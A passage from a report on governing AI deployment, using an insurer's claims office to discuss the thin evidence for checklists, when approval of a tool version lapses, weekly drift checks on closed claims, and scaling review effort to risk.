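There is hardly any direct evidence that AI checklists or certificates reduce harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the measurement of AI governance in its report *Measuring Up* and found "little evidence about whether governance interventions are achieving their intended aims" (quoted in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Organisations tend to count published policies and completed risk assessments, which are easier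 to count than harms avoided. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, likewise found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

Surgery offers a better-studied comparison. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists under a provincial policy. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklists for almost every operation. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist, and the Ontario hospitals had less room to improve. The results may also differ because the eight hospitals changed how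 their teams worked, while some in Ontario mainly filled in the form.

Official clearance of a product does not replace the office's own tests. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

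The case for demonstrations therefore rests mostly on logic. If nobody answers the test report, the office knows its channel is broken, whether or not a study has shown that working channels reduce harm.

### When approval lapses

The head of claims approves version 3.2 of the tool for use on small payouts and refusals by handlers who have passed the test. The approval should state all of this and an expiry date no more than a year away. If any of these details change, the approval no longer covers how the office is using the tool.

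OMB calls such a change a *significant modification*, which it defines as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". The definition includes significant changes to the tool's scope or purpose. It is a practical test for any deployer. A new button colour would not meet it, but a new model could, by making both the limits statement and the reviewers' training wrong.

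A provider may also change the model without telling anyone or updating the version number. The contract should forbid this, but the office can also check. It could keep 200 closed claims, run them through the live tool each week with sending blocked, and count how many switch between payout and refusal compared with the drafts at launch. Some will switch by chance. If six usually do, the office could set an alarm at 13, which chance alone would trigger only about once in two years. An update that tripled the usual number would trigger it about nine times in ten. The check would miss an update that made the letters worse without changing the decisions, so someone should also read a few of the drafts.

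When a new group starts using the tool, the renewal needs to cover only the rows that may differ for that group. If the insurer hires an outside call centre to review refusals at weekends, the tool's error rate stays the same, but the catch rate, the pause and the route for concerns may differ, so the office should repeat those three rows for the call centre.

Using the tool for something new means going through most of the table again. Drafting decisions on battery fires would be an obvious new use. Judging each handler's productivity from the tool's drafts would be a less obvious one, and it would need checking because nobody has tested whether the tool is fair to staff who get the difficult claims.

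### The case against heavy gates

All this takes time, and meanwhile people go without the tool's benefits. If everything else were ready, four weeks of silent running would cost the claims office £57,600 in agency staff, and claimants would wait longer for routine payouts. Webb counts an organisation's failure to adopt useful AI among the potential harms. In the memorandum that requires the impact assessment, OMB also tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". Slow approval can also push staff to use unapproved tools, as the intern did with ChatGPT despite a judge's ban.

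Estimates of the lost benefit deserve some scepticism. The National Audit Office finds that promises of large savings from AI have not yet come true, partly because a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time. The claims office can count on saving its agency bill, but it should be more careful about putting a price on the other hours saved.

Much of the delay is also avoidable. Silent running costs almost nothing extra if it happens during staff training, and the half-size pilot ends the agency bill eight weeks before the full launch.

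The amount of preparation can also depend on the risk. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to start by asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that he would not send a washing machine with AI in it through governance. OMB suggests streamlining approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If the claims office wanted a tool to summarise its own staff meetings, it would probably need only a short statement of the tool's limits, a rule about data and the name of someone to tell about problems. One manager could approve it in an afternoon.

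The weakness of scaling is that the person who judges the stakes may want the tool. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products as no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant's output is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact either. That is more debatable, because a score can determine who gets an interview even if a person makes the final choice.

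If an official decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes is not high-impact, OMB requires the official to notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer can reverse the decision at any time, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. In the claims office, internal audit could classify tools, so that a project team in a hurry cannot describe a tool that refuses claims as one that only drafts letters.
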